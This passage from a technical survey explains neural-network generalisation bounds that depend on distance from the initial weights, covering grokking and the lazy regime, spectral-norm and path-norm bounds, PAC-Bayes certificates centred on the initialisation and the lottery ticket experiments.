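Kumar and colleagues also connect the transition to the quantity in Arora and colleagues' bound, yᵀK⁻¹y, which approximates r² near the lazy regime. If this quantity is large, the weights have to move so far that the linear approximation can fail. The label-dependent bound is therefore weakest on the tasks where a network is most likely to leave the lazy regime, and it cannot explain good generalisation there.

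The evidence does not show that every case of grokking works this way. In the transformer, which used weight decay, the loss departed from the linear model's early on, yet the network still grokked. Kumar and colleagues therefore call the transition a sufficient but not necessary mechanism for grokking. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives a formal account in which a fast phase leads to the lazy solution and a much slower phase to a solution with learned features. It also notes that without weight decay the transition tends to come later and be less sharp.

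Earlier explanations attributed grokking to a falling weight norm, but Kumar and colleagues found grokking in networks without weight decay whose norm rose. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the causal role of the norm remains unclear. That debate concerns the norm measured from zero, which can fall while r, the distance from initialisation, grows. For example, if training shrinks a weight vector from length 10 to length 6 without changing its direction, the norm falls by 4 and r rises from 0 to 4.

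## Bounds that contain the norm of the weight change

The bound of Arora and colleagues uses the labels to predict how far the weights move, but it applies only to networks that stay in the lazy regime. A more general approach is to train the network, measure how far its weights moved, and insert that distance into a theorem that holds for every network at the same distance, whether or not it is lazy. Because the theorem must cover the worst of those networks, its bound can again depend on width and depth.

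### What the starting point adds and what the change costs

Take a linear model with one output and inputs of length at most B. Every weight vector within distance r of w0 has the form w0 + u, where u has length at most r, so the Rademacher complexity of this set is

R = E [ (1/n) Σ σᵢ w0·xᵢ ] + E [ max over u of (1/n) u·Σ σᵢxᵢ ]

The first term is zero. The initial weights do not depend on the random signs, so on average their outputs neither match nor oppose them. The change u is different, because the maximum picks it after the signs are known. The best u points in the same direction as Σ σᵢxᵢ. As in the proof for linear networks, this sum has an average length of at most B√n, so

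R ≤ rB/√n

With r = 5, inputs of length 1 and 10,000 examples, the limit is 0.05, whether w0 has length 0 or 1,000. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* proves the same for a matrix with several outputs, except that the limit is multiplied by the square root of the number of outputs. Magen and Shamir note that w0 still has no real effect if a fixed function is applied to the single output, provided the function's value never changes by more than a constant times the change in its input.

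In a network with a hidden layer, the bound also depends on the initial weights. The initial hidden layer maps each input to a fixed vector of h features, which training can combine in many ways by changing the output weights. This adds a term of roughly the norm of the output weights times the typical norm of the feature vector, divided by √n. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 1/√h, the norm of the feature vector is on average no larger than that of the input, at any width, so the term stays small as long as the norm of the output weights does.

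### Margin bounds for deep networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound for networks of any depth. For a ReLU network with d weight matrices, and without logarithmic factors, it is

test error ≤ training error at margin γ + (B / γ√n) · (s₁ s₂ … s_d) · (Σ (Dᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2)

plus a small term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n). Here sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i after training. Dᵢ is the distance term: take the length of the change in each unit's incoming weights, and add these lengths over all units in the layer. The theorem measures the change from any reference matrix chosen without the data, so w0 is allowed.

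The proof explains most of the formula. It replaces each layer with a nearby one from a finite list, so it only has to consider finitely many networks. The logarithm of the list's length grows with the square of Dᵢ but only logarithmically with the size of the matrix, which is why h does not appear in the formula. Each replacement causes a small error, and every later layer can magnify that error by up to its spectral norm, which is why the formula contains a product of spectral norms. The formula divides by the margin because a larger margin allows a larger error in the outputs.

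Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, derived a similar bound more simply, from the effect of random perturbations to the trained weights. It has the same product of spectral norms, margin and √n, but the last factor becomes

d √h · √(Σ rᵢ²/sᵢ²)

In the original theorem, rᵢ is the Frobenius norm of layer i measured from zero. Bartlett and colleagues state a version with reference matrices, in which rᵢ is the distance layer i moved.

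Both bounds can still grow with width. If all h units of a layer move equally far, each moves rᵢ/√h, and these distances add up to Dᵢ = √h·rᵢ. If only one unit moves, Dᵢ = rᵢ. The first bound therefore avoids the factor √h only when the change is concentrated in a few units, while the second always contains it. Up to logarithmic factors, the first bound is always at least as tight as the second. Both bounds also depend on depth. The product grows exponentially with d unless the spectral norms are close to 1, and if all layers are alike, the last factor contributes a further factor of d^(3/2) to each bound.

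With plausible numbers, the bounds are loose even when the weights hardly move. For example, a network might have five layers of width 1,000 with spectral norms of 2, which is typical of a random initialisation, and each layer might move a distance of 1, spread evenly over its units. The product of spectral norms is then 32, and the last factor is about 177 in either bound. With inputs of length 1, a margin of 10 and 50,000 examples, the limit is about 2.5 even without the constants and logarithms, so it is vacuous.

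Measuring from w0 still makes a large difference. Neyshabur and colleagues compared their bound with one based on the number of weights, assuming the most favourable margins and spectral norms. Theirs is smaller only if each layer's Frobenius norm is well below √(h/d) times its spectral norm. A random square matrix has a Frobenius norm of about √h/2 times its spectral norm, so the original version offers no real improvement for weights close to a random initialisation. When the norm is measured from w0, the condition applies to the distance rᵢ instead. If rᵢ stays constant, the condition becomes easier to satisfy as the network gets wider.

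Bartlett and colleagues tested their bound by training AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and random labels. The margins were similar in the two cases, but after division by the bound's complexity term they were clearly smaller for random labels, as expected. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The experiments provide little evidence about distance from initialisation, because the reference matrices for AlexNet were zero rather than the initial weights. Changing the norm in the distance term also made a negligible difference, so the results support the spectral norms and margins more than any particular measure of distance.

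### Counting the movement of each hidden unit

For networks with one hidden layer, *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* obtains a better bound by treating each hidden unit separately. Let βⱼ be the distance that unit j's incoming weights move, and αⱼ the length of its outgoing weights. If one fixes limits on all these values before training, the movement contributes a term proportional to

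(B / γ√n) · Σ αⱼβⱼ

This sum is at most the Frobenius norm of the output layer times the distance r moved by the hidden layer, with no further factor of √h. But the values of αⱼ and βⱼ are not known before training, so the theorem has to be extended to all possible values. This replaces the sum with the product of norms and adds a term of order √(h/n). In the version with explicit constants, the extra term is at least 3√(5h/n). With 50,000 examples, it exceeds 1 at about 1,100 hidden units, regardless of the weights. The paper removes the extra term for very wide networks, but this weakens the main term.

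The measurements suggest that the main term is related to how well networks generalise. The paper trained networks with 8 to 32,768 hidden units on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and stopped when the cross-entropy reached 0.01 or after 1,000 passes. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 units were enough to fit the training data, but wider networks kept doing better on new data. On CIFAR-10, αⱼ and βⱼ both shrank faster than 1/√h, so the sum of their products fell as units were added. A unit's trained weights were almost at right angles to its initial weights in small networks, but pointed in almost the same direction in large ones.

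The resulting bound was the only one compared that kept falling as width increased, even for networks with about 100 million weights. The bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues fell at first and then rose, although the paper computed both relative to the random initialisation. All the bounds were vacuous, so the result concerns their trend, not their size.

The paper also proves that the sum over units is hard to avoid. For a hidden layer that starts at zero, it constructs inputs on which the Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times Σ αⱼβⱼ · B/√n, even when the spectral norm of the change is no larger than the largest βⱼ. The complexity can then exceed the product of the two layers' spectral norms by a factor of √h, which cannot happen in a linear network.

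### What a limit on the Frobenius norm can guarantee

*Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length* (Daniely and Granot, 2019) addresses whether a limit on r alone could give a similar guarantee for deeper networks. Its approach is to count the bits needed to describe a function approximately. *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks* (2022) explains the idea as a message from Alice to Bob. Alice knows the function and sends a random string of bits, from which Bob constructs an estimate. The estimate must be right on average and have limited variance. If b bits are enough for a variance of 1, averaging the estimates from 1/ε² separate messages reduces the typical error to ε. Up to constants and logarithms, b/ε² examples then ensure that training and test error differ by at most ε for every function in the set.

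In a linear layer, Alice's message has to describe only the change in the weights, because Bob can know the initial weights in advance. Daniely and Granot's formula gives 874 bits for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, which has a million entries, when the change has a Frobenius norm of 3 and the inputs have length at most 1.

For networks with a fixed number of layers of width h and h inputs between −1 and 1, they proved that about h·r²/ε² examples are enough if no layer moves further than r. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues requires about h²r²/ε² examples, and a count of the weights gives about h². With h = 1,000 and r = 5, the new bound is about 25,000/ε² examples, compared with a million weights. The gain over counting weights disappears when r² approaches h, as it does if distance is measured from zero. The theorem requires each layer's initial matrix and its change to have bounded spectral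 norms. It covers sigmoid units and a smoothed version of the ReLU, but not the ReLU itself.

Magen and Shamir show that such guarantees depend on the function applied to the matrix's outputs. In their lookup example, this function combines all the outputs at once, and a change of length 1 can fit any labels. If the matrix starts at zero, a limit on r does guarantee generalisation even for functions of this kind, but the number of examples required grows exponentially with r²/ε². For r = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 2¹⁰⁰, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lookup example rules out even this weak guarantee for some non-zero starting matrices. Whether any guarantee exists therefore depends on the starting point, which had no effect in the linear model with one output.

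The width-independent bound for smooth hidden units applies when the same function acts on each unit separately and a final layer adds up the results. For inputs of length at most 1, the weights' movement from initialisation contributes a term of order r(1 + s₀)/√n times the norm of the output weights, where s₀ is the spectral norm of the initial matrix.

A learning algorithm can generalise even when uniform convergence fails. Magen and Shamir turn their negative result into a learning problem that stochastic gradient descent solves, even though training and test error are not close for every function in the ball. It can therefore be possible to prove generalisation for a particular algorithm even when an argument about the whole ball fails.

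### The path norm from initialisation

Lei and Xie found a way to keep the sum over hidden units without the extra √(h/n). For a network with one output, let vⱼ be the output weight of hidden unit j, and let wⱼ and wⱼ⁰ be its incoming weights after and before training. The path norm from initialisation is

κ = Σ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖

If the network has several outputs, the sum also runs over all of them. This is the path norm of the change, and its value hardly varied with width in their experiments.

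Their bound on the generalisation gap for inputs of length 1 is, apart from constants and logarithms,

κ/√n + (‖v‖/n) · √(Σ ReLU(wⱼ⁰·xᵢ)²) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

where the sum in the second term runs over all units and examples. The second term is the cost of recombining the initial features. The bound holds for every trained network at once, so no one has to guess the movement of each unit in advance. It also covers other activation functions whose slope is bounded.

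The proof first separates out the units that moved less than some small distance, since these cannot change the outputs much. For each remaining unit, Lei and Xie divide the change in its output by the distance its weights moved. The result is at most the length of the input, however far the unit moved. They can then take κ out of the expression, which leaves a measure of how well the best single unit can match the random signs. Non-zero initial weights were an obstacle for older proofs. Lei and Xie get round it by sorting the units into groups by distance, each covering a range twice as wide as the one before, so that the distance is nearly constant within a group.

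Choosing the best of h units contributes only about √(ln h) to the bound. In the explicit version of the theorem, if κ takes its largest possible value, the factor that contains the width rises from about 7.8 at 64 units to 11.5 at 262,144. A factor of √h would grow 64-fold over the same range.

The path norm is at most r times the Frobenius norm of the output weights. For ReLU networks with one output, Lei and Xie prove that the complexity of the set of all networks within these two norm limits is at least a constant times that product divided by √n, provided r is well above the length of the shortest initial weight vector wⱼ⁰. Their proof uses networks in which a single unit has all the movement and output weight. Limits on the two Frobenius norms alone therefore cannot give a much better guarantee than one based on their product. Any further improvement has to come from trained networks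 having a path norm below that maximum.

### Sparse movement and the path norm

Lei and Xie give an example in which the path norm is much smaller than the product of the Frobenius norms. Every output weight is 1/√h, and training moves only one hidden unit, by a distance r. The path norm is then r/√h, while the product of the Frobenius norms is r. At width h = 262,144, the path norm is smaller by a factor of 512.

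This seems to favour sparse changes, but the two measures also differ in how they relate to the output. With an output weight of 1/√h, moving one unit has little effect. To raise the output by 1 for an input of length 1, a single active unit has to move by √h. Training could instead move half the units by 2/√h each, as in the lazy regime. For a width of 10,000, the movement terms in the different bounds are:

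| Measure of the hidden layer's change | Half the units move by 0.02 each | One unit moves by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance r | 1.4 | 100 |
| Sum of unit movements (Bartlett and colleagues) | 100 | 100 |
| √h · r (Neyshabur and colleagues) | 141 | 10,000 |
| Path norm (Lei and Xie) | 1 | 1 |

Both changes have the same effect on this input and the same path norm, but the distance r is about 70 times larger for the sparse change. The path norm therefore gives no reason to expect sparse changes to generalise better than spread-out ones with the same effect, but it does allow a good bound for networks in which only a few units changed a lot. It doesn't measure sparsity within a unit, because it uses the Euclidean length of the change in the unit's incoming weights.

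### Bounds below 1 in practice

Lei and Xie calculated their bound and several older ones, with all constants, for networks trained on two tasks. The first was to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart in MNIST, with 13,007 training images and up to 2¹⁸ hidden units. The largest of these networks had more than 20,000 weights per training image. The second was to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 2⁶ to 2¹⁷ hidden units. Lei and Xie scaled every image to length 1 and repeated the training with five random seeds. Their bound was the only one in the comparison that stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks.

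The comparison leaves out the bound based on description length, whose constants are hard to calculate, and it omits a smoothness factor from the bound of Magen and Shamir because ReLUs are not smooth. Neither choice unfairly favours the new bound over the remaining ones. But staying below 1 is a low standard for a task with two classes of similar size, where guessing gives an error of about 0.5.

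The path norm also has to be small. With 13,007 images of length 1, the movement term is at least 0.074κ, so the bound can stay below 1 only if κ is below about 13. Lei and Xie's networks met this condition on easy tasks, with training that could end before the network fitted every example. Fitting every example with a large margin would generally require the weights to move further. The theorem and the experiments cover only networks with one hidden layer, and the experiments use only two classes, although the theorem allows any number.

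The experiments varied the width but used only the true labels and a fixed number of examples. They therefore do not show whether the bound rises with label noise, as the real gap does, or whether it falls as the training set grows. It might not fall, because κ may also increase with n.

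## A bound centred on the initial weights

The bounds in the previous section have to hold for the worst network within a given distance. The average error of a network whose weights receive random noise is easier to control, and a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limits this average. The bound compares noise around the trained weights with noise around a point chosen before training. If that point is w0, the bound depends directly on r.

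### How the divergence becomes a distance

The method starts with a prior P, a probability distribution over weights that one must fix before seeing the data. After training, one picks a second distribution, the posterior Q, which may depend on the data in any way. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Q does not have to follow from P by Bayes' rule. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it will be loose.

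The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(v)/P(v)) over weights v drawn from Q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when Q favours weights that were very unlikely under P. Its unit, the nat, is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. In the form given by García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, every Q satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

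average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

where both averages are over weights drawn from Q. If P gives equal probability to K functions and Q selects one of them, the divergence is ln K, and the formula almost matches the earlier bound for a finite set.

Now let P add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every initial weight, and let Q add the same kind of noise to every trained weight. Then

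ln(Q(v)/P(v)) = (‖v − w0‖² − ‖v − w‖²) / 2σ²

For v drawn from Q, ‖v − w‖² averages pσ² and ‖v − w0‖² averages pσ² + r². The terms with p cancel, which leaves

KL(Q‖P) = r² / 2σ²

For an illustration, take 60,000 examples and 95% confidence:

| Distance from the prior's centre | Noise σ | Divergence in nats | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 5,000 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 500,000 | 2.04 |
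| 5 | 0.1 | 1,250 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 125,000 | 1.02 |

A distance of 50 is realistic for a prior centred on the origin. A network with 2.4 million weights of typical initial size 0.035 starts about 54 from the origin, so its bound would be vacuous even before training.

### Flatness as the other half of the bound

The same distance of 5 gives a limit of 0.10 or 1.02, depending on σ. More noise lowers the penalty, but the first term of the bound rises if the noisy network misclassifies more training examples. A short distance therefore gives a good bound only if the solution is also flat, meaning that its error hardly increases when noise of size σ is added to the weights.

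This condition is demanding because the noise affects every weight. With a million weights and σ = 0.05, the noise moves them a total distance of about 50, ten times as far as training did in the first row. Its component along the direction of the weight change is typically only 0.05, so it does not simply undo the training. The number of weights cancelled out of the divergence, but it matters here because the same σ moves the weights farther when there are more of them.

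Flatness alone is a poor measure of generalisation for ReLU networks. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged but makes the second layer much more sensitive to noise of a fixed size. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that a PAC-Bayes bound balances sharpness, the opposite of flatness, against the norm of the weights, and that rescaling that lowers one often raises the other.

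Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sharpness and complexity together on collections of trained networks in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* With suitable measures, when one network in a pair had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, it usually had the smaller generalisation gap too. Sharpness under sizeable perturbations often worked much better than the curvature at the solution, which fits a bound that uses noise of a definite size. However, none of their four complexity measures was the distance from w0. The nearest was the norm measured from zero, so the experiment supports pairing flatness with some measure of complexity but does not test r.

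### The first bounds below 1

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first bounds of this kind below 1 for networks with many more weights than training examples. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to train fully connected ReLU networks to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They trained on 55,000 images until almost no training errors remained.

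Dziugaite and Roy then ran a second round of training to minimise an upper limit on the bound itself. Starting from the SGD weights, they used gradient descent to adjust the centre of Q and a separate noise level for each weight. The prior stayed centred on w0, with one noise level for all weights. They chose that level from a list fixed in advance, which loosens the bound slightly. Separate noise levels let Q add more noise to the weights that tolerate it, but they also add terms to the divergence beyond the one for distance.

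| Hidden layers | Labels | Weights (p) | SGD test error | Noisy network's test error | Divergence in nats | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 600 units | True | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| One, 1,200 units | True | 943,000 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 |
| Two, 300 units each | True | 326,000 | 0.015 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 |
| Two, 1,200 units each | True | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
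| One, 600 units | Random | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.503 | 201,131 | 1.352 |

The bounds for true labels are five to six times the noisy network's actual error, but well below the 0.5 that guessing would give. They also grow slowly with network size. In the networks with two hidden layers, going from 300 to 1,200 units multiplied the number of weights by about seven and the divergence by only 1.5. The bounds are this low partly because they use a version of the theorem that is tighter at low error rates. For the first network, the square-root formula would give a bound of about 0.24.

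Dziugaite and Roy report much better bounds with the prior centred at w0 than at zero, and they explain the difference by the symmetry argument that Nagarajan and Kolter later adopted. For comparison, they calculated an older bound based on a path norm measured from zero. It became vacuous during the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen much below chance.

With random labels, the divergence was 39 times as large as with true labels on the same architecture. The bound's exact value of 1.352 is less informative than this contrast, because the optimisation did not find the best Q. Setting Q equal to P would have given a divergence of zero and a bound of about 0.5.

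### Which network the bound covers

These bounds apply to a network that draws new weights from Q for each prediction, not to the network that SGD returned. The centre of Q moved during the second round of training, and Dziugaite and Roy found this movement necessary for bounds as low as theirs. With true labels, the movement was small relative to the noise, as the SGD weights were closer to the new centre than any of 10,000 random draws from Q. SGD had therefore reached a large region of good networks on this task. The experiment does not explain why SGD reached such a region or show that it must do so.

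*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) shows that, if the loss is smooth, adding a further penalty turns a bound for the noisy network into one for the single network at its centre. This step is difficult in practice. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* that a good guarantee for a single network requires Q to be tightly concentrated around it. The noise is then small, so any distance from the prior's centre adds a large penalty to the bound.

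Minimising the bound can also make the network less accurate. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on all ten MNIST digits, with the prior centred on random initial weights. Their best bound was 0.316, and the noisy network's test error was 9.2%, compared with 1.5% for ordinary training. They observe that the divergence tends to dominate the objective, so the posterior often cannot move far from the prior.

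On CIFAR-10, which is harder still, García-Pérez and colleagues used priors centred on random weights and obtained error bounds of about 0.74 to 0.76 for small networks with four or five layers. Guessing gives an error of 0.9. They report no useful bounds for networks with nine or more layers.

### When the best centre is not w0

The prior may depend on the source of the data, as long as it does not depend on the sample used to calculate the bound. For Gaussian noise of a fixed size, Dziugaite and colleagues show that the best centre is w̄, the average of the final weights over all the training samples that one might have drawn, starting from the same initialisation. The squared distance from w0 then splits into two parts:

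average r² = ‖w̄ − w0‖² + average ‖w − w̄‖²

The first part is movement common to all samples, and the second depends on the particular sample. Centring the prior on w̄ removes the first part from the bound. A network can therefore move far from w0 and still have a good bound, if other samples would have taken it to nearly the same place. This weakens the case for r as the explanation, because r also includes movement that need not loosen the bound.

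Calculating w̄ requires knowing the data distribution, but training on part of the sample gives an estimate. The bound must then use only the remaining examples, although the final network may train on the whole sample. With this method, Dziugaite and colleagues obtained an error bound of about 11% on MNIST for noise centred on the actual SGD weights. The bound became looser when SGD continued to a lower training error, which suggests that the extra training moved the weights in less predictable ways.

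They also constructed a problem in which no prior fixed before seeing the data can give a useful bound. A linear classifier learns from 100 examples, each with a few informative inputs and many noisy ones. Because the step size shrinks during training, noise in the earliest examples has a large effect on the final weights. Even the best prior for this data distribution gives a vacuous bound, whereas a prior that uses the first 24 examples gives a bound of about 0.15. A vacuous bound centred on w0 is therefore not evidence that a network generalises badly.

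Learned priors greatly reduced the bounds of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. The table gives the lowest bound they found in each setting:

| Network | Bound, random centre | Bound, learned centre | Test error of the learned centre | Test error of the final noisy network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.316 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.217 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
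| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Not reported | 0.167 | 0.149 | 0.148 |

The last two columns show a problem with using these bounds as explanations. Almost all the learning had already happened when the prior was in place, and the small remaining distance is not a distance from initialisation. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) shows that testing the prior's centre on the reserved examples gives bounds that are competitive with or better than earlier learned-prior bounds. For instance, if the first network's centre misclassified 2.0% of 30,000 reserved images, Hoeffding's inequality would limit its true error to about 2.7% with 95% confidence, without any PAC-Bayes theory.

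Lotfi and colleagues therefore prefer priors fixed without the data, and obtain an error bound of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 with one that favours compressible networks. Dziugaite and colleagues agree that a held-out test certifies that a network generalises without explaining why. But they think priors learned from data can give insight into why, if good generalisation depends on properties of the data that no generic prior captures.

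### A ball around a designed starting point

*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* uses the same pair of Gaussians to decide how to train a network. It sets the initial weights so that the network computes the scattering transform, a fixed sequence of filters that measures statistics of an image's texture. These weights do not depend on the training data, so they can serve as the prior's centre. The network is then trained with a penalty on r², partly to keep it close to an algorithm that people can interpret.

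Its bound covers the trained network itself, without noise. The proof assumes that, everywhere in the ball, changing each layer by a spectral norm of up to τ alters the outputs by less than a quarter of the margin. It then sets σ so that random noise stays within this limit at least half the time. For d matrices with at most h rows and columns, that gives

σ = τ / √(2h ln(4dh))

The noise allowed in each weight shrinks with width, so the bound contains a factor of √h. With 60,000 examples and three matrices of width 1,000, the bound can be below 1 only if r is less than about 0.6τ. In the paper's stability proof for scattering networks with more than one filtering step, τ also shrinks as the ball grows, so the bound grows faster than linearly in r. The paper uses the bound to justify limiting r during training and measures performance on held-out data.

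In experiments on four image datasets, networks that stayed closer to the scattering transform, relative to the norm of their initial weights, tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. The same architecture with random initial weights had a larger gap than this trend would predict from its distance. The quality of the starting point therefore also seems to matter, but the bound does not distinguish between equally stable starting points chosen without the data.

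## The lottery ticket experiments

The bounds in the last two sections depend on how far the weights move. Training might also reach only a small set of functions because it relies on few of the weights. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) looked for small parts of a network that can learn the whole task on their own.

Engineers already knew that pruning could often remove over 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. But when they retrained the pruned network from new random weights, it usually learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin found that the pruned network often learns well if its remaining weights start from the values they had before the original network was trained.

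### How to find a winning ticket

Their method, iterative magnitude pruning, works as follows:

1. Give the network random weights and save them as w0.
2. Train the network to completion.
3. Remove the weights with the smallest absolute values, typically 20% of those that remain, by fixing them at zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in w0.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough.

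After ten rounds, about 11% of the weights remain. The procedure produces a mask that records which weights to keep. The remaining subnetwork is a winning ticket if it matches the full network's test accuracy in the same number of training steps or fewer when trained alone from its original initial weights.

Frankle and Carbin began with Lenet, a fully connected network with 266,000 weights, on MNIST. A ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples set aside during training) 38% earlier than the full network. Tickets had higher test accuracy than the full network until only 3.6% of the weights remained, when accuracy fell back to the full network's level. On CIFAR-10, they pruned three small convolutional networks with 1.7 to 4.3 million weights. The best tickets were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full networks, and tickets remained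 more accurate until only about 2% of the weights were left.

The tickets also generalised better. By the end of training, the full networks and all but the smallest tickets fitted every training example, yet the tickets had higher test accuracy, by up to 0.35 percentage points on MNIST.

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random weights. With 21% of Lenet's weights, the ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate, so the mask alone cannot explain the result. The exact initial values are not essential either. Adding noise half as large as the typical initial weight barely changed a ticket's accuracy, and even with noise three times as large as the weights, tickets did better than the control.

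### The hypothesis and the conjecture

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large, randomly initialised network contains at least one winning ticket. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that SGD finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork when it trains the full network, but they described this as untested. On this view, large networks are easier to train because they contain more potential tickets.

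The conjecture would explain more about generalisation, because it implies that most of a large network's weights hardly matter. But the pruning experiments do not test it. These train a ticket with all the other weights fixed at zero, whereas training the full network changes those weights too. A subnetwork that can learn alone is therefore not necessarily the part that learns when the whole network is trained.

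### Resetting to an early training step

At the usual learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, Frankle and Carbin failed to find winning tickets in two larger networks, VGG-19 and a 20-layer residual network. They succeeded when they used a lower rate or raised the rate gradually at the start of training.

To find out why, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of a network from the same weights but with different SGD noise, meaning that the order of examples and the random changes to the images differed. They then measured the error of the networks on the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. They called a network stable if the error rose by less than two percentage points along this line.

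The table shows how many points of accuracy the subnetworks lost compared with the full network. A negative number is a gain.

| Network | Weights kept | Reset to w0 | Same mask, new random weights | Stable from w0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 3.5% | 0.1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, low learning rate | 8.6% | −0.2 | 4.1 | Yes |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, usual rate | 16.8% | 3.2 | 2.9 | No |
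| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, low learning rate | 5.5% | 0.1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, usual rate | 1.5% | 2.8 | 2.7 | No |

Where the subnetwork was unstable, its original weights were no better than new random ones. The same was true of ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, which each lost 2.4 points.

Frankle and colleagues solved this by resetting the remaining weights to their values after a short period of training the full network, which they call rewinding. This period was the first 0.8% of training for ResNet-20, 1.6% for VGG-16, 3.5% for Inception-v3 and 5.5% for ResNet-50. From around these points, the subnetworks were stable and matched the full networks. Subnetworks with randomly chosen masks did not match them, however late the rewinding point.

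These early steps account for much of the learning. At its rewinding point, ResNet-20 had an error of about 30%, compared with 90% for guessing and 8.3% after full training. The subnetworks of ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, at their own rewinding points, were about as far from their initial weights as from their final ones. The rewound weights also depend on the training data, so a PAC-Bayes bound would have to treat them as a learned prior. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes the lottery ticket idea as still a hypothesis, with substantial but not universal support.

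When trained from w0, the unstable subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 could not reach zero training error, but after rewinding they could. Their failures from w0 were therefore partly failures to fit the training data, so the experiments show which subnetworks are trainable as well as which ones generalise.

Stable runs can also end far apart in weight space and still produce equally good networks. When two copies of the full ResNet-20 were trained from the point where it became stable, the final distance between them was more than half the distance the network travels over all of training. Yet every network on the line between them had full test accuracy.

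### Setting weights to zero or leaving them at w0

Pruning sets the removed weights to zero instead of leaving them at w0, so it does not produce a sparse update. A trained ticket differs from w0 in almost every weight, because training changes the weights that remain and the mask sets the rest to zero.

The mask alone can move the network a long way from w0. In the earlier example, training moved a layer of width 1,024 a distance of 3. Setting a random 80% of that layer's initial weights to zero moves it by about 29, and even zeroing the 80% smallest in magnitude moves it by about 19.

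In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested whether it matters that the removed weights are set to zero. They repeated the experiments on the MNIST network and the three small convolutional networks, but froze the removed weights at their initial values, so that the trained network really was a sparse update of w0. These networks did significantly worse than ordinary tickets, except perhaps at very high levels of pruning, where ordinary tickets have so many zeros that parts of the network are disconnected.

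Zhou and colleagues suspected that setting removed weights to zero works well because magnitude pruning mostly removes weights that training was already moving towards zero. They therefore set a removed weight to zero only if training had moved it in that direction, and froze the other removed weights at their initial values. The resulting networks matched ordinary tickets at low levels of pruning and did better at high levels. As controls, they tried setting the same number of removed weights to zero at random, and setting to zero only those that had moved away from it. Both did significantly worse. Applying the mask therefore makes some of the changes that training would make, so the success of tickets is not evidence that a network can learn equally well with most of its weights left at w0.

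Their experiments with the remaining weights show that the signs of the initial values matter. They replaced the initial values with new random values, with a shuffled version of the old ones, or with a single constant size for every weight in a layer. All three replacements worked better when each weight kept its original sign. The constant with the original signs worked as well as the original weights. For normally distributed weights, this replacement moves the starting point by about 64% of the length of the whole weight vector, so a ticket does not have to start close to w0.

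*Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) also reports that the signs of the weights are crucial for carrying useful information from a pruned network to any randomly initialised one.

### Masks that work without training

If a mask does some of the work of training, it might be enough by itself. Zhou and colleagues first used a simple rule that keeps weights which had become large in training without changing sign, and applied the mask to the untrained network. They then trained masks directly. Each weight had an adjustable number that set its probability of being kept, and gradient descent changed only these numbers. They also scaled up the remaining weights in each layer to compensate for the missing ones. The test accuracies were:

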